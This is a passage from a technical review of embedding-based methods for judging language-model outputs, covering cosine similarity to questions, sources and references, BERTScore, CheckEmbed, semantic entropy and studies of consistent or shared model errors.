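CLIP's limitations carried over to the reward. In another task, Rocamonde and colleagues could train an agent to drive a car up a mountain only after they rendered the scene with more realistic textures. For the humanoid poses, they needed the largest publicly available CLIP model. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures to known weaknesses such as poor spatial reasoning. A robot on one leg looks much like a robot on two, so the failed pose resembles an on-topic error.

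### When the false answer is closer

With text, wrong answers can score higher than right ones. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Marín took one true and one false answer to each question and tested how well five methods could tell them apart.

| Method | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between question and answer | 0.365 | 0.340–0.392 |
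| Entailment model | 0.311 | 0.286–0.336 |
| Directional index, cross-validated | 0.535 | 0.473–0.600 |
| Directional index, using all true answers | 0.579 | 0.551–0.607 |
| Classifier trained on raw embeddings | 0.731 | 0.706–0.756 |

Cosine similarity does worse than guessing because the false answers tend to be closer to their questions than the true answers are. The entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, favours the false answers even more strongly.

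Marín designed the directional index to use more geometric information than a single angle. It subtracts the question's embedding from the answer's and scales the difference to length 1, which gives the direction from question to answer. Averaging these directions over verified pairs gives a reference direction, and the index is the cosine between a new answer's direction and the reference. When Marín computed the reference from 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%, rotating through the whole set, the result was indistinguishable from guessing. The 0.579 comes from a version in which the true answers being tested were also used to compute the reference direction.

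How far the cosine reverses is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. An earlier test in Marin's *Semantic Grounding Index* (2025), on 800 TruthfulQA answers, gave an AUROC of 0.478. False answers were again closer to the question, but only slightly, with an average angle of 0.763 radians compared with 0.782 for true answers. The choice of encoder may explain some of the gap between the two results.

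Marín attributes the classifier's AUROC of 0.731 to writing style rather than to information about truth in the embeddings, because TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more hedged, while its false ones are short and blunt. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this explanation in *Judging by the Cover*. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer, including word count, hedging and number of negations. This classifier never saw the questions and used no embeddings, yet its AUROC on 790 TruthfulQA pairs was 0.715, almost as high as Marín's.

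Style can therefore account for nearly all of the 0.731, but Marín seems to have picked the wrong features. Removing the hedging feature or the word count lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01, while removing the negation features lowered it to 0.592. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Calling this "style" is a little unfair, because "No" is often the right reply to a question based on a misconception. Namjoo and colleagues make the same point, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, wording shouldn't reveal so much about which answers are true.

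They also wrote 131 pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length. A classifier built on the encoder BGE-large and trained on TruthfulQA was right on only 34.4% of these, well below the 50% expected from guessing, evidently because it had learned the cues. After training on a subset of TruthfulQA with most of the surface cues removed, it reached 45.8%, which is still no better than guessing.

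None of this directly explains the cosine, which involves no training on true and false labels. The cosine probably favours false answers because misconceptions stay closer to the terms of the question. For example, a TruthfulQA-style question might be "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?" TheTruthfulQA-style misconception "The gum stays in your stomach for seven years" fits the premise that something happens and describes it. The true answer, "Nothing unusual, since the body passes what it can't digest", contradicts that premise and moves on to digestion in general. People also repeat the misconception whenever the question comes up, so the two probably appear together often in the web text used to train an encoder. The cleaned subset of 476 pairs could help to test this. The six surface features reach an AUROC of only 0.528 on it, so if the cosine still favoured the false answers there,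 the wording they measure could not be the main cause.

The entailment model may go wrong partly because of its training data. Namjoo and colleagues found that their six features also partly predict the labels in two standard entailment datasets, with AUROCs of 0.641 for MultiNLI and 0.591 for SNLI. If a model learns from such data that negation usually signals a contradiction, it will score true answers that begin with "No" too low.

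Reversing the cosine would turn 0.365 into 0.635 on TruthfulQA, but would be a bad idea elsewhere. In Marín's test with answers made up by a person, the true answer was usually closer. Whether the true or the wrong answer is closer depends on where the wrong answers come from, which a developer seldom knows in advance.

### Comparing the angle to the question with the angle to the source

If the system also supplied a source document, closeness to the question can be a warning sign. A language model that ignores the document may simply rephrase the question, a habit that Marin calls semantic laziness. The Semantic Grounding Index (SGI) measures this by dividing the answer's angle to the question by its angle to the source:

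SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

Each angle θ is the arccosine of the corresponding cosine similarity. An SGI above 1 means the answer is closer to the source, and an SGI below 1 means it is closer to the question.

Suppose someone asks why Australia built a new capital, and the source explains that Sydney and Melbourne both wanted the role. Say the embeddings of the question and the source are 70 degrees apart. Four answers might then have these made-up angles:

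| Answer | Angle to question | Angle to source | SGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital." | 60° | 40° | 1.50 |
| "Australia built a new capital because it needed one." | 30° | 50° | 0.60 |
| "Brisbane and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital." | 60° | 41° | 1.46 |
| A sentence about baking bread | 85° | 80° | 1.06 |

With a cut-off of 1, the index flags only the empty answer about needing a new capital. It can diagnose only this kind of unfaithfulness, which Marín calls the query-proximate variant, where an answer stays near the question and does not draw on the source. The Brisbane answer misreports the source but passes because it stays close to it. The bread sentence is far from both texts but passes because it happens to be slightly nearer the source.

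The index penalises copying the question, since a copy has an angle of 0 to the question and so an SGI of 0. But it rewards copying the source document. A verbatim copy has an angle of 0 to the source, so the ratio grows without limit as a response approaches one, even if most of the document is unrelated to the question.

The SGI also works less well when the question and the source are similar. By the triangle inequality, the answer's angles to the two texts can differ by at most the angle between those texts. If the question and the source are only 10 degrees apart, an answer 40 degrees from the source must be between 30 and 50 degrees from the question, so the SGI is between 0.75 and 1.25. If they are 70 degrees apart, the SGI for such an answer can range from 0.75 to 2.75. In Marin's 2025 tests, the AUROC was 0.72 for the third of cases with the smallest angles between question and source,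 and 0.83 for the third with the largest. Those tests used HaluEval, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so some of the apparent success may be due to this difference in length.

### Off-topic answers and evasions

Closeness to the question is most useful for catching replies that don't address it. Contrastive training pushes the embeddings of unrelated texts apart, so an off-topic reply, or an answer meant for another user, should score well below a real attempt. A low cut-off is safer than a high one, because a short correct answer may score lower than a long wrong one.

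Evasions are easy to catch if they change the subject or stay vague, as in "That is a fascinating topic with a long history". RAGAS should do particularly well with vague replies, since a language model given only the reply is unlikely to guess the question. But "I'm not sure what the capital of Australia is" repeats almost the whole question and may outscore "Canberra" under either method. A second cut-off near the top of the scale can catch plain copies of the question, though an evasion that adds a few words may still score below it.

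## Scoring closeness to a reference answer or source document

Developers often compare the output with a text they trust, usually a reference answer or a source document, rather than with the question. A reference answer, such as "Canberra" or a solution written by an expert, states what is correct. A source document, such as a news article to summarise or a web page found by a search, only limits what the output may claim.

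Closeness to a reference answer is easy to confuse with closeness to a source document. If the question is when Parliament moved to Canberra and the source is an encyclopedia article on the city, the article may fully support an output that gives Canberra's population, even though that output doesn't answer the question. The amount an output should cover also differs, since a good answer includes everything essential in its reference, while a good summary omits most of its source.

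### Computing the two scores

With a reference answer, the developer embeds the output and the reference with the same prefix and takes their cosine.

A source document takes more work because it is usually much longer than the output:

1. Split the document into passages short enough for the encoder, and embed each one.
2. Split the output into sentences or claims, and embed those.
3. Give each sentence s its highest cosine with any passage p: support(s) = max cos(s, p).
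4. Flag sentences with low support, or combine the values into one score.

Take an article with three passages, one on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, one on Parliament's move from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927, and one on Canberra's population and university. With made-up cosines, four output sentences might score as follows:

| Output sentence | Rivalry | Move | Population | Support |
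|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Parliament moved to Canberra in 1972. | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Walter Burley Griffin won the contest to design the city. | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Bread needs time to rise. | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A cut-off of 0.7 flags the bread sentence and the Griffin sentence. The Griffin sentence is true but missing from the article, so flagging it is right if the developer wants faithfulness to the article and a false alarm if the developer wants factual correctness. The sentence with the wrong year passes in both cases. The maximum similarity to any one passage can also undervalue a sentence that combines facts from two passages, because together they may fully support it without either being especially close to it.

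If a search system chose the passages, it probably chose them because their embeddings were close to the question's. An error on the same topic will tend to be close to them too. The developer can search with the output sentence instead, but the nearest passage to a false sentence may be the one that refutes it, as with the year 1972. Choosing the passage with the highest cosine is a good way to find the relevant one, but it doesn't show whether that passage supports the sentence.

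### BERTScore

A single vector for a whole text doesn't show which words differ. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the token vectors separate. Their score matches every token in one text with the most similar token in the other, then averages the cosines. Doing this in each direction gives two numbers:

precision = average, over the output's tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

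recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any output token

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the output contains something the reference lacks, and recall falls when the output leaves out part of the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose the reference is "Parliament sits in Canberra" and the output is "Parliament sits in Sydney". In the table, each word is a token, the rows are output tokens, the columns are reference tokens, and the cosines are made up.

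| | Parliament | sits | in | Canberra | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| sits | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| in | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Sydney | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The row maxima average 0.94, which is the precision. The column maxima are the same four numbers, so recall and F1 are also 0.94. "Sydney" matches "Canberra" well because both are Australian cities in the same position in the sentence. Models like BERT learn mostly by predicting hidden words from their context, and either city would fit after "Parliament sits in". Two years would match for the same reason, so changing 1927 to 1972 would probably lower the scores only slightly too.

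The loss from a wrong word also shrinks as the text gets longer. If every other token matches perfectly and the wrong one has cosine x with the token it is matched to, the score of an n-token text drops by (1 − x)/n. With x at 0.85 and 30 tokens, the drop is 0.005. Averaging a text into one vector is worse, because the loss then shrinks roughly as 1/n².

Zhang and colleagues optionally give rare words more weight. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so "in" counts for little and "Canberra" for a lot. With weights of 3, 4, 0.2 and 5 for the four reference tokens, recall in the example falls from 0.94 to 0.92. Most of the weight is now on the two words that matter, including "Canberra", but the encoder still gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" similar embeddings.

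### What BERTScore gets right

The main alternative to BERTScore in 2019 was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference. Zhang and colleagues give an example where BLEU ranks two outputs wrongly. For the reference "people like foreign cars", it scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two consecutive words with the reference, even though the second is much closer in meaning. BERTScore can give credit for "imported" because its embedding is close to that of "foreign". This tolerance of paraphrase is the best argument for comparing embeddings.

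In a 2018 collection of machine translations covering 14 translation directions, BERTScore's F1 had a higher rank correlation with human ratings of single sentences than BLEU did in every direction. From German to English, the correlation was 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. For whole translation systems, BLEU already had correlations above 0.94 in most directions, so there was less room for improvement. BERTScore did worse than BLEU on the five systems that translated from Turkish to English (0.499 against 0.657), but a correlation based on five systems means little.

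In image captioning, how well BERTScore matched human judgment depended heavily on the choice between precision and recall. Across 12 captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlation was −0.105 for precision and 0.322 for F1. Presumably a short, generic caption gets good precision because nothing in it conflicts with the reference, while people prefer captions that mention what matters in the picture.

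Human ratings of translations and captions reflect overall quality, so a high correlation with them doesn't show that a metric can detect one wrong fact. The original BERTScore evaluation came closer to testing this by using sentence pairs with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Both sentences contain the same words, so a metric has to rely on context to tell them apart. In separating true paraphrases from false ones, BERTScore's F1 had an AUROC of 0.761 on ordinary pairs of questions and 0.685 on the pairs with swapped words. BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

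In the same test, the score of a BERT classifier trained on ordinary question pairs fell from 0.963 to 0.351, so it tended to score the false paraphrases higher than the true ones. Adding swapped pairs to its training data raised its score to 0.831. The model therefore had access to the information needed to tell the sentences apart, but used it only after training on near misses.

### Later tests of its blind spots

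Hanna and Bojar analysed BERTScore by type of error in 2021. He, Zhang and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on many metrics in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022). They scored texts written by people against other people's versions, then damaged the texts in a controlled way and scored them again. A metric failed if the damaged texts did not get a lower average score, or if more damage did not lower the score further.

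BERTScore failed when He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries. The four-word example helps explain why. If the output stops after "Parliament sits" and its token vectors stay the same, the poor match for "Sydney" no longer counts, so precision rises from 0.94 to 0.98, while recall falls to 0.76 and F1 to 0.86. In the real summaries, the gain in precision cancelled out the loss in recall, so F1 did not fall. He and colleagues suspect that different people's summaries of an article have more in common near the beginning, which would mean the missing endings had added little to recall. Every metric passed the same test on single-sentence translations, where the clean text and the reference differed by only a few words.

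Recall has the opposite weakness. Submitting the whole article as its own summary received a high recall score, as expected, since the article contains nearly everything a reference summary could mention. He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight in F1. More weight on recall would help detect missing endings but would also reward copying more.

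They don't list negation or the replacement of sentences with irrelevant ones as blind spots for BERTScore. This is limited evidence that BERTScore detects these errors, because a metric passes the test if its average score falls as more sentences are negated. The average can fall slightly while many individual false texts still score higher than true ones. The errors were also artificial and made it obvious which version was worse.

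Two embedding scores can also disagree about the same outputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Re²*, trained the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B on peer reviews of scientific papers and compared its reviews with human ones. After training, the average cosine similarity between whole model and human reviews rose from 0.46 to 0.73, but BERTScore's precision barely changed and its recall fell from 58.6 to 53.1 out of 100. Neither score measures whether the model's criticisms were valid, and a review with the right tone and format may be close to a human one without identifying the same faults.

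### Invented biographies

Li and Shi (2026) made a much larger comparison in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. Their score, NameRank, is meant to measure how many language models recognise a given person, tool or paper. They asked 36 models about each of 4,685 entities, giving the name and a short description, such as a person's role, employer and field. The models could reply "unknown". For each entity, the researchers had a reference text of 100 to 200 words with specific facts from reliable records.

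Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged each response. It counted the entity as recognised only if the response gave a specific, correct fact that was hard to guess and not in the prompt. As a check, Li and Shi included fictional people, and the judge almost never credited a model with recognising one.

They also computed the cosine between each response and its reference text:

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Mean cosine |
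|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 84,518 | 0.88 |
| Not recognised, excluding refusals | 43,831 | 0.80 |

The means differ by 0.08 in the expected direction, but the two sets of scores overlap so heavily that Li and Shi found no threshold that separates them. If both sets were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, the AUROC would be about 0.76, and a cut-off halfway between the means would misclassify 31% of each group. The real distributions may be narrower or wider.

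An invented biography scores well because the prompt supplies most of what the embedding captures. A model asked about a mathematics professor who works on partial differential equations can write about a doctorate, some theorems and a few prizes without any other information about the person. The true biography covers the same subject in the same style and at a similar length, and differs in the names, dates and titles, which are a small part of the text. Li and Shi found the most extreme failures among little-known researchers with common names, for whom models wrote confident, entirely fabricated biographies.

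Recognised and unrecognised responses do not correspond exactly to true and false ones. A response that only restates the prompt counts as unrecognised even if it is all true, and a recognised response needs only one good fact and may also contain errors. The figures also pool very different entities. Famous ones supply more of the recognised responses, and their reference texts may be easier to resemble, so the gap between a true and a false biography of the same person could be smaller or larger than 0.08. But a developer who screened biographies by similarity alone would face much the same mixture.

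### Word overlap against embeddings

If embeddings treat similar names as nearly equal, simply counting shared words might work better. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, compared both approaches. Like RAGAS, their method has a language model guess the instruction behind a response. The researchers tried nine ways of measuring how similar the guess was to the real instruction and counted how often each led to the best of four responses, where guessing would give 25%. These are five of the nine, averaged over four sizes of Qwen3 model:

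| Similarity measure | Best response chosen |
|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Similarity rating by the language model Qwen3-32B | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa-Large embeddings | 27.7% |

Word-level F1 uses the same formula as BERTScore's F1, but a word only counts if it appears in both texts. Wang and colleagues suggest that word-level F1 did better because instructions are short and often depend on one name or place. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, but an instruction about one is useless for the other.

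The result is weaker evidence against embeddings than it looks in the table. Accuracy with word-level F1 varied by about two points between runs, so its lead over BERTScore is small, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models. RoBERTa-Large was trained to predict hidden words and had no contrastive training on whole texts, so a modern sentence encoder might do considerably better than 27.7%. The test also compared instructions with other instructions, whereas an answer and its reference may be longer and differ more in wording.

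Counting shared words doesn't reliably solve the problem with names either. If we ignore articles, as Wang and colleagues do, "Plan a weekend in Los Angeles" shares three words with the instruction "Plan a weekend in New York City" and has a word-level F1 of 0.55. "Suggest a two-day itinerary for New York City" also shares three words but is longer, so it scores 0.46, even though it is a paraphrase and the other has the wrong city. Word overlap registers the change of city but gives it no more weight than the change from "plan" to "suggest".

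### Correct answers that score low

A correct answer can differ from the reference in its facts or its wording. Embeddings reduce the problem of wording but don't remove it. Suppose the reference is again "Parliament sits in Canberra" and the output is "Canberra houses the legislature". If the best matches for the output's four words have cosines of 0.88, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.80, its precision is 0.73, compared with 0.94 for "Parliament sits in Sydney". A cut-off between those numbers accepts the false sentence and rejects the true one.

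Differences in content are harder to fix. Li and Shi considered grading each response by how much of the reference text it covered, but decided against it because a model may have learned facts about a person that the reference omits. Suppose there are 20 notable facts about a researcher and the reference lists eight. A response that correctly states six of the 20, chosen at random, would on average include 6 × 8/20 = 2.4 of the reference's facts, or only 30% of them.

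The reference can also omit details that the answer includes. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of an answer that correctly says Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If the reference contains only her name, the extra detail lowers precision whether or not it is true.

The remedy depends on how many good answers exist. For a question with a single short answer, the developer can ask the model for that answer alone, which removes most of the variation in content. For captions and translations, several references help, and BERTScore takes the highest score among them. For a peer review or a biography, no practical number of references would cover all the good answers. A low score may only mean that the output differs from the references, so it is safer to have a person check low-scoring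 outputs than to reject them automatically.

### Translations detached from their source

Similarity to a source works best when the expected error is a large change of subject. Translation systems sometimes produce a fluent sentence that has little or nothing to do with the original. Researchers call this a detached translation, and a reader who doesn't know the source language may not notice the error.

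According to Alansari and Luqman, Dale and colleagues looked for such translations by comparing the embeddings of the source and the translation. This requires a multilingual encoder, which gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The LaBSE encoder did substantially better than another encoder, LASER. Dale and colleagues also tried using an entailment model to check whether the translation follows from the source and the source from the translation.

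Translation suits this method for two reasons. A detached translation is off-topic, so its embedding should be far from the source's. A translation should also convey everything in its source, so the source can largely serve as a reference answer. A short summary, by contrast, may have a low cosine with a long article simply because it covers only a small part of it. Even for translation, the method would probably miss an error such as one wrong number or a missing "not".

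Alansari and Luqman consider similarity more informative for summaries and for answers based on a supplied document than for open questions, where the error is usually a false claim about the world. They also warn that encoders are less reliable for languages with little training data. Translation systems are especially prone to adding or changing meaning in those languages, so the check may be least reliable where errors are more likely. Before relying on it for such a language, a developer should score some translations known to be good, since an encoder that handles the language badly may give them low cosines too.

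## Scoring closeness to other outputs

If a developer has no trusted reference text, they can compare an output with other outputs. These may be other answers from the same model to the same prompt, in which case the score measures how consistent the model's answers are. Consistency is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The developer can also use older outputs that did well by some other measure, such as posts that many people shared. Closeness to those outputs is evidence of quality only if similar texts are about equally good.

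### CheckEmbed

Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024), in *CHECKEMBED*, measure agreement in four steps:

1. Send the same prompt to the language model k times, so that no reply can draw on an earlier one.
2. Embed each whole reply as one vector.
3. Compute the cosine of every pair of replies and arrange the results in a k × k matrix.
4. Summarise the matrix, for instance by its mean and standard deviation.

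Suppose three of four replies have cosine similarities of 0.96 with one another, and the fourth has 0.70 with each of them. The matrix of similarities has a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.13, excluding the diagonal, which compares each reply with itself. The matrix also shows which reply differs from the rest. When Besta and colleagues checked the very low scores in one such matrix, they found poor replies, including one that had extracted a single definition from a legal document.

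Their rule of thumb is that an answer is very likely to be good if the mean is above 0.9 and the standard deviation is below 0.05. The rule is fragile, since their own example of a confident result narrowly fails it with a standard deviation of 0.06. The 0.9 cut-off also can't work for every encoder, since in Marín's test gte-small gave an average similarity of 0.92 even between the true answers and the human-made false ones.

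The method's main advantage is speed. Comparing ten replies takes ten embeddings and 45 cosine calculations, and Besta and colleagues measured it to be 30 to 300 times faster than methods that compare tokens or sentences. That figure excludes the time spent generating the nine extra replies, which all these methods need.

### How well CheckEmbed worked

The best evidence comes from 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate, and each biography's accuracy score is the average of these marks. The table shows how strongly several methods' scores correlated with the accuracy scores, where 100 is a perfect correlation.

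| Method | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CheckEmbed, with six encoders | 66.8–73.6 | 72.6–76.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| BERTScore in place of whole-answer embeddings | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 57.4 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 39.7 | 39.4 |

CheckEmbed did about as well as the best competitor. Its rank correlation was between 61 and 69 with two replies per biography and between 71 and 75 with eight. Further replies added little. Biographies suit the method because a model that knows little about a person will probably invent a different career each time.

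Besta and colleagues showed that CheckEmbed clearly separates pairs of passages with similar meanings from pairs with different meanings. They made the different pairs by asking a language model for descriptions of two different things, of the same length and style. The test therefore shows that embeddings can tell topics apart, which is much easier than detecting an on-topic error.

They also had GPT-4o insert between one and ten false facts into summaries of legal texts. The scores dropped clearly only when there were more than five errors. In scientific descriptions, a single error was enough. However, the prompt told the model to invent the errors, so repeated samples presumably contained different ones. A model that has learned a false fact from its training data would tend to repeat it, so its samples would agree.

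The results on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, are weaker still. CheckEmbed's best F1 was 0.85 for summaries and 0.89 for question answering. The reported recalls are consistent with 696 of the 900 summaries and 740 of the 900 answers belonging to the class to be detected. If so, putting every text in that class would give a higher F1, 0.87 for summaries and 0.90 for answers. In the third task, turning structured data into prose, four of the six encoders had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.36, the same scores as giving all 900 texts one label.

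Besta and colleagues also tested images, asking an image generator for between one and five copies of an object. As the requested number rose, the images more often showed the wrong number of objects and resembled one another less. But five tennis balls can be arranged in many more ways than one ball can, so the similarity might have fallen even if every count had been right.

### Other ways to measure agreement

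SelfCheckGPT tests one answer sentence by sentence against the other samples. As Besta and colleagues describe it, the BERTScore version finds the best match for a sentence in each sample and averages these matches:

support(s) = (1/k) Σ (highest BERTScore between s and any sentence of sample j)

The entailment version averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. Either version can identify the doubtful sentence in a long answer, which a single vector per answer can't do, but it needs a separate comparison for each pair of sentence and sample.

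A developer who needs an answer rather than a warning can pick the most central sample, the one closest on average to all the others:

centrality(aᵢ) = (1/(k − 1)) Σ cos(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all j other than i

This is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. "Risk" here means the expected loss from choosing an answer, assuming the right one is a random draw from the model's own answers. The method always selects an answer, even when the samples have little in common, so a developer should also check how high the selected answer's centrality is.

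Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces distance with logic. An entailment model checks whether each of two answers follows from the other, and if so they go into the same group. If a share p of the samples falls into each group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0 if all samples mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. Kalai's birthday shows why entropy can be a better measure than distance. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, so each answer forms its own group and the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three samples. But three sentences that differ only in the date might easily have cosines of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. Their mean of 0.94 and standard deviation of 0.01 would pass CheckEmbed's rule, although at least two of the dates must be wrong.

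Semantic entropy is harder to apply to long answers. Two good summaries seldom entail each other, because each contains details that the other omits. Strict grouping could then put every summary in its own group and assign high entropy to answers that don't conflict.

### Seven samples with the same error

Suppose a developer asks a model for Australia's capital ten times and gets "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times. With the made-up embeddings from the first section, the two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.89. Of the 45 pairs of samples, 24 match exactly and 21 contain one "Sydney" and one "Canberra".

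| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the matrix | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 |
| Centrality of "Sydney" | 0.96 |
| Centrality of "Canberra" | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 |

The mean and standard deviation are the same as in the legal example that Besta and colleagues call very certain. "Sydney" is the most central answer and would also win a majority vote. Semantic entropy is a somewhat better warning, though 0.61 is still low compared with the 2.30 that ten different answers would produce. If all ten samples had said "Sydney", the entropy would be 0 and the mean cosine 1.

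None of these calculations depends on which city is the capital. If the cities are swapped so that seven samples are right, the mean, standard deviation and entropy stay the same, and "Canberra" gets the higher centrality.

Taking more samples doesn't help either, because it gives a better estimate of the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" 70% of the time, the chance that most samples are "Sydney" is about 85% with ten samples and over 99.9% with a hundred.

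Agreement can still be useful when many errors are guesses. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to another 20, and guesses differently each time on the remaining 20. Requiring strong agreement removes the guesses and cuts the error rate from about 40% to 25%. The 20 repeated errors remain no matter how strict the requirement is.

### How often consistent answers are wrong

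Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether the most common answer from models in the GPT-4.1 family is more likely to be right when a larger share of samples give it. Participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples for each of their assigned questions, 265,000 samples in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

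The rank correlation was positive in every condition but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was mostly higher for AIME, perhaps because two wrong calculations seldom produce the same number by chance, while a four-option question has only three possible wrong answers.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA, but its consistency was the weakest sign of a correct answer. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below its 52% error rate over all GPQA cases. Agreement was a better sign for a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, when it reasoned step by step. Its error rate was 42% over all cases and 28% when its samples strongly agreed. The models date from 2025, so the rates for current ones will differ.

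Part of the agreement came from the position of the answers. When Ding shuffled the four options, some of the apparent confidence depended on their order. A developer can easily repeat this test for any multiple-choice task.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They compared a model's default answer with 15 random samples and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. In tests on science and trivia questions with models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

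Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two datasets. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54. This drop is partly due to the definition, since self-consistent errors are those on which samples agree. Values below 0.5 arise because correct answers sometimes vary more than repeated errors do.

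### Errors that several models share

A natural remedy is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. They also trained classifiers to recognise a model's self-consistent errors from its internal states. The classifiers' AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, and from 0.81 to 0.93 when a second model's internal states were added.

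Larger comparisons give more reason for caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

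These figures are compatible with the 9.6%. Suppose the second model is wrong on a quarter of the questions that the first gets wrong, gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and does so consistently in two thirds of them. The overlap is then 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.67, or about 10%. A second model can therefore expose most repeated errors by getting the answer right. But if the two models agree, the developer learns less than they would from two independent opinions.

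Adding more models has limits too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice legal questions, reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting a stronger one may also explain part of that gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

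Shared errors don't necessarily mean that two models work alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that agreement on wrong answers also depends on how attractive the wrong options are. Almost any model that gets Australia's capital wrong might choose Sydney over Wagga Wagga. This matters for comparing models, but makes little difference to a developer using agreement as a check, because the models agree on the wrong answer either way.

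Most of these studies of shared errors used multiple-choice questions, where two answers either match or don't. Embeddings make the problem worse because different wrong answers, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", can also count as near agreement.

### Whether hallucinations have their own distances

Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, claim that distances follow a different pattern for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023, after Llama 2's training data ended but before Llama 3's did. They then assumed that all of Llama 2's answers were hallucinated and all of Llama 3's were correct, though they acknowledged that a few of Llama 3's might not be. The experiment does not test whether the two models agree.

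They extracted between one and ten keywords from each answer and embedded these instead of the full text. Then they measured the distance between every two answers from the same model. With 16 answers per question, each model produced 1,024 answers, which form 523,776 pairs. Only 7,680 of those pairs, or 1.5%, are answers to the same question. Most of the measured distances are therefore between answers to different questions, such as one about cryptocurrencies and one about the Women's World Cup.

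The difference between the two sets of distances was statistically significant, but with half a million pairs even a tiny difference would be. To classify a new answer, Ricco and colleagues measured its distances to the stored answers of both models and checked which model's pattern they fitted better. The best accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. It came from one of 210 combinations of settings, and the other accuracies in their tables range from 47% to 63%. If they picked the best combination by its test accuracy, 66% is an overestimate.

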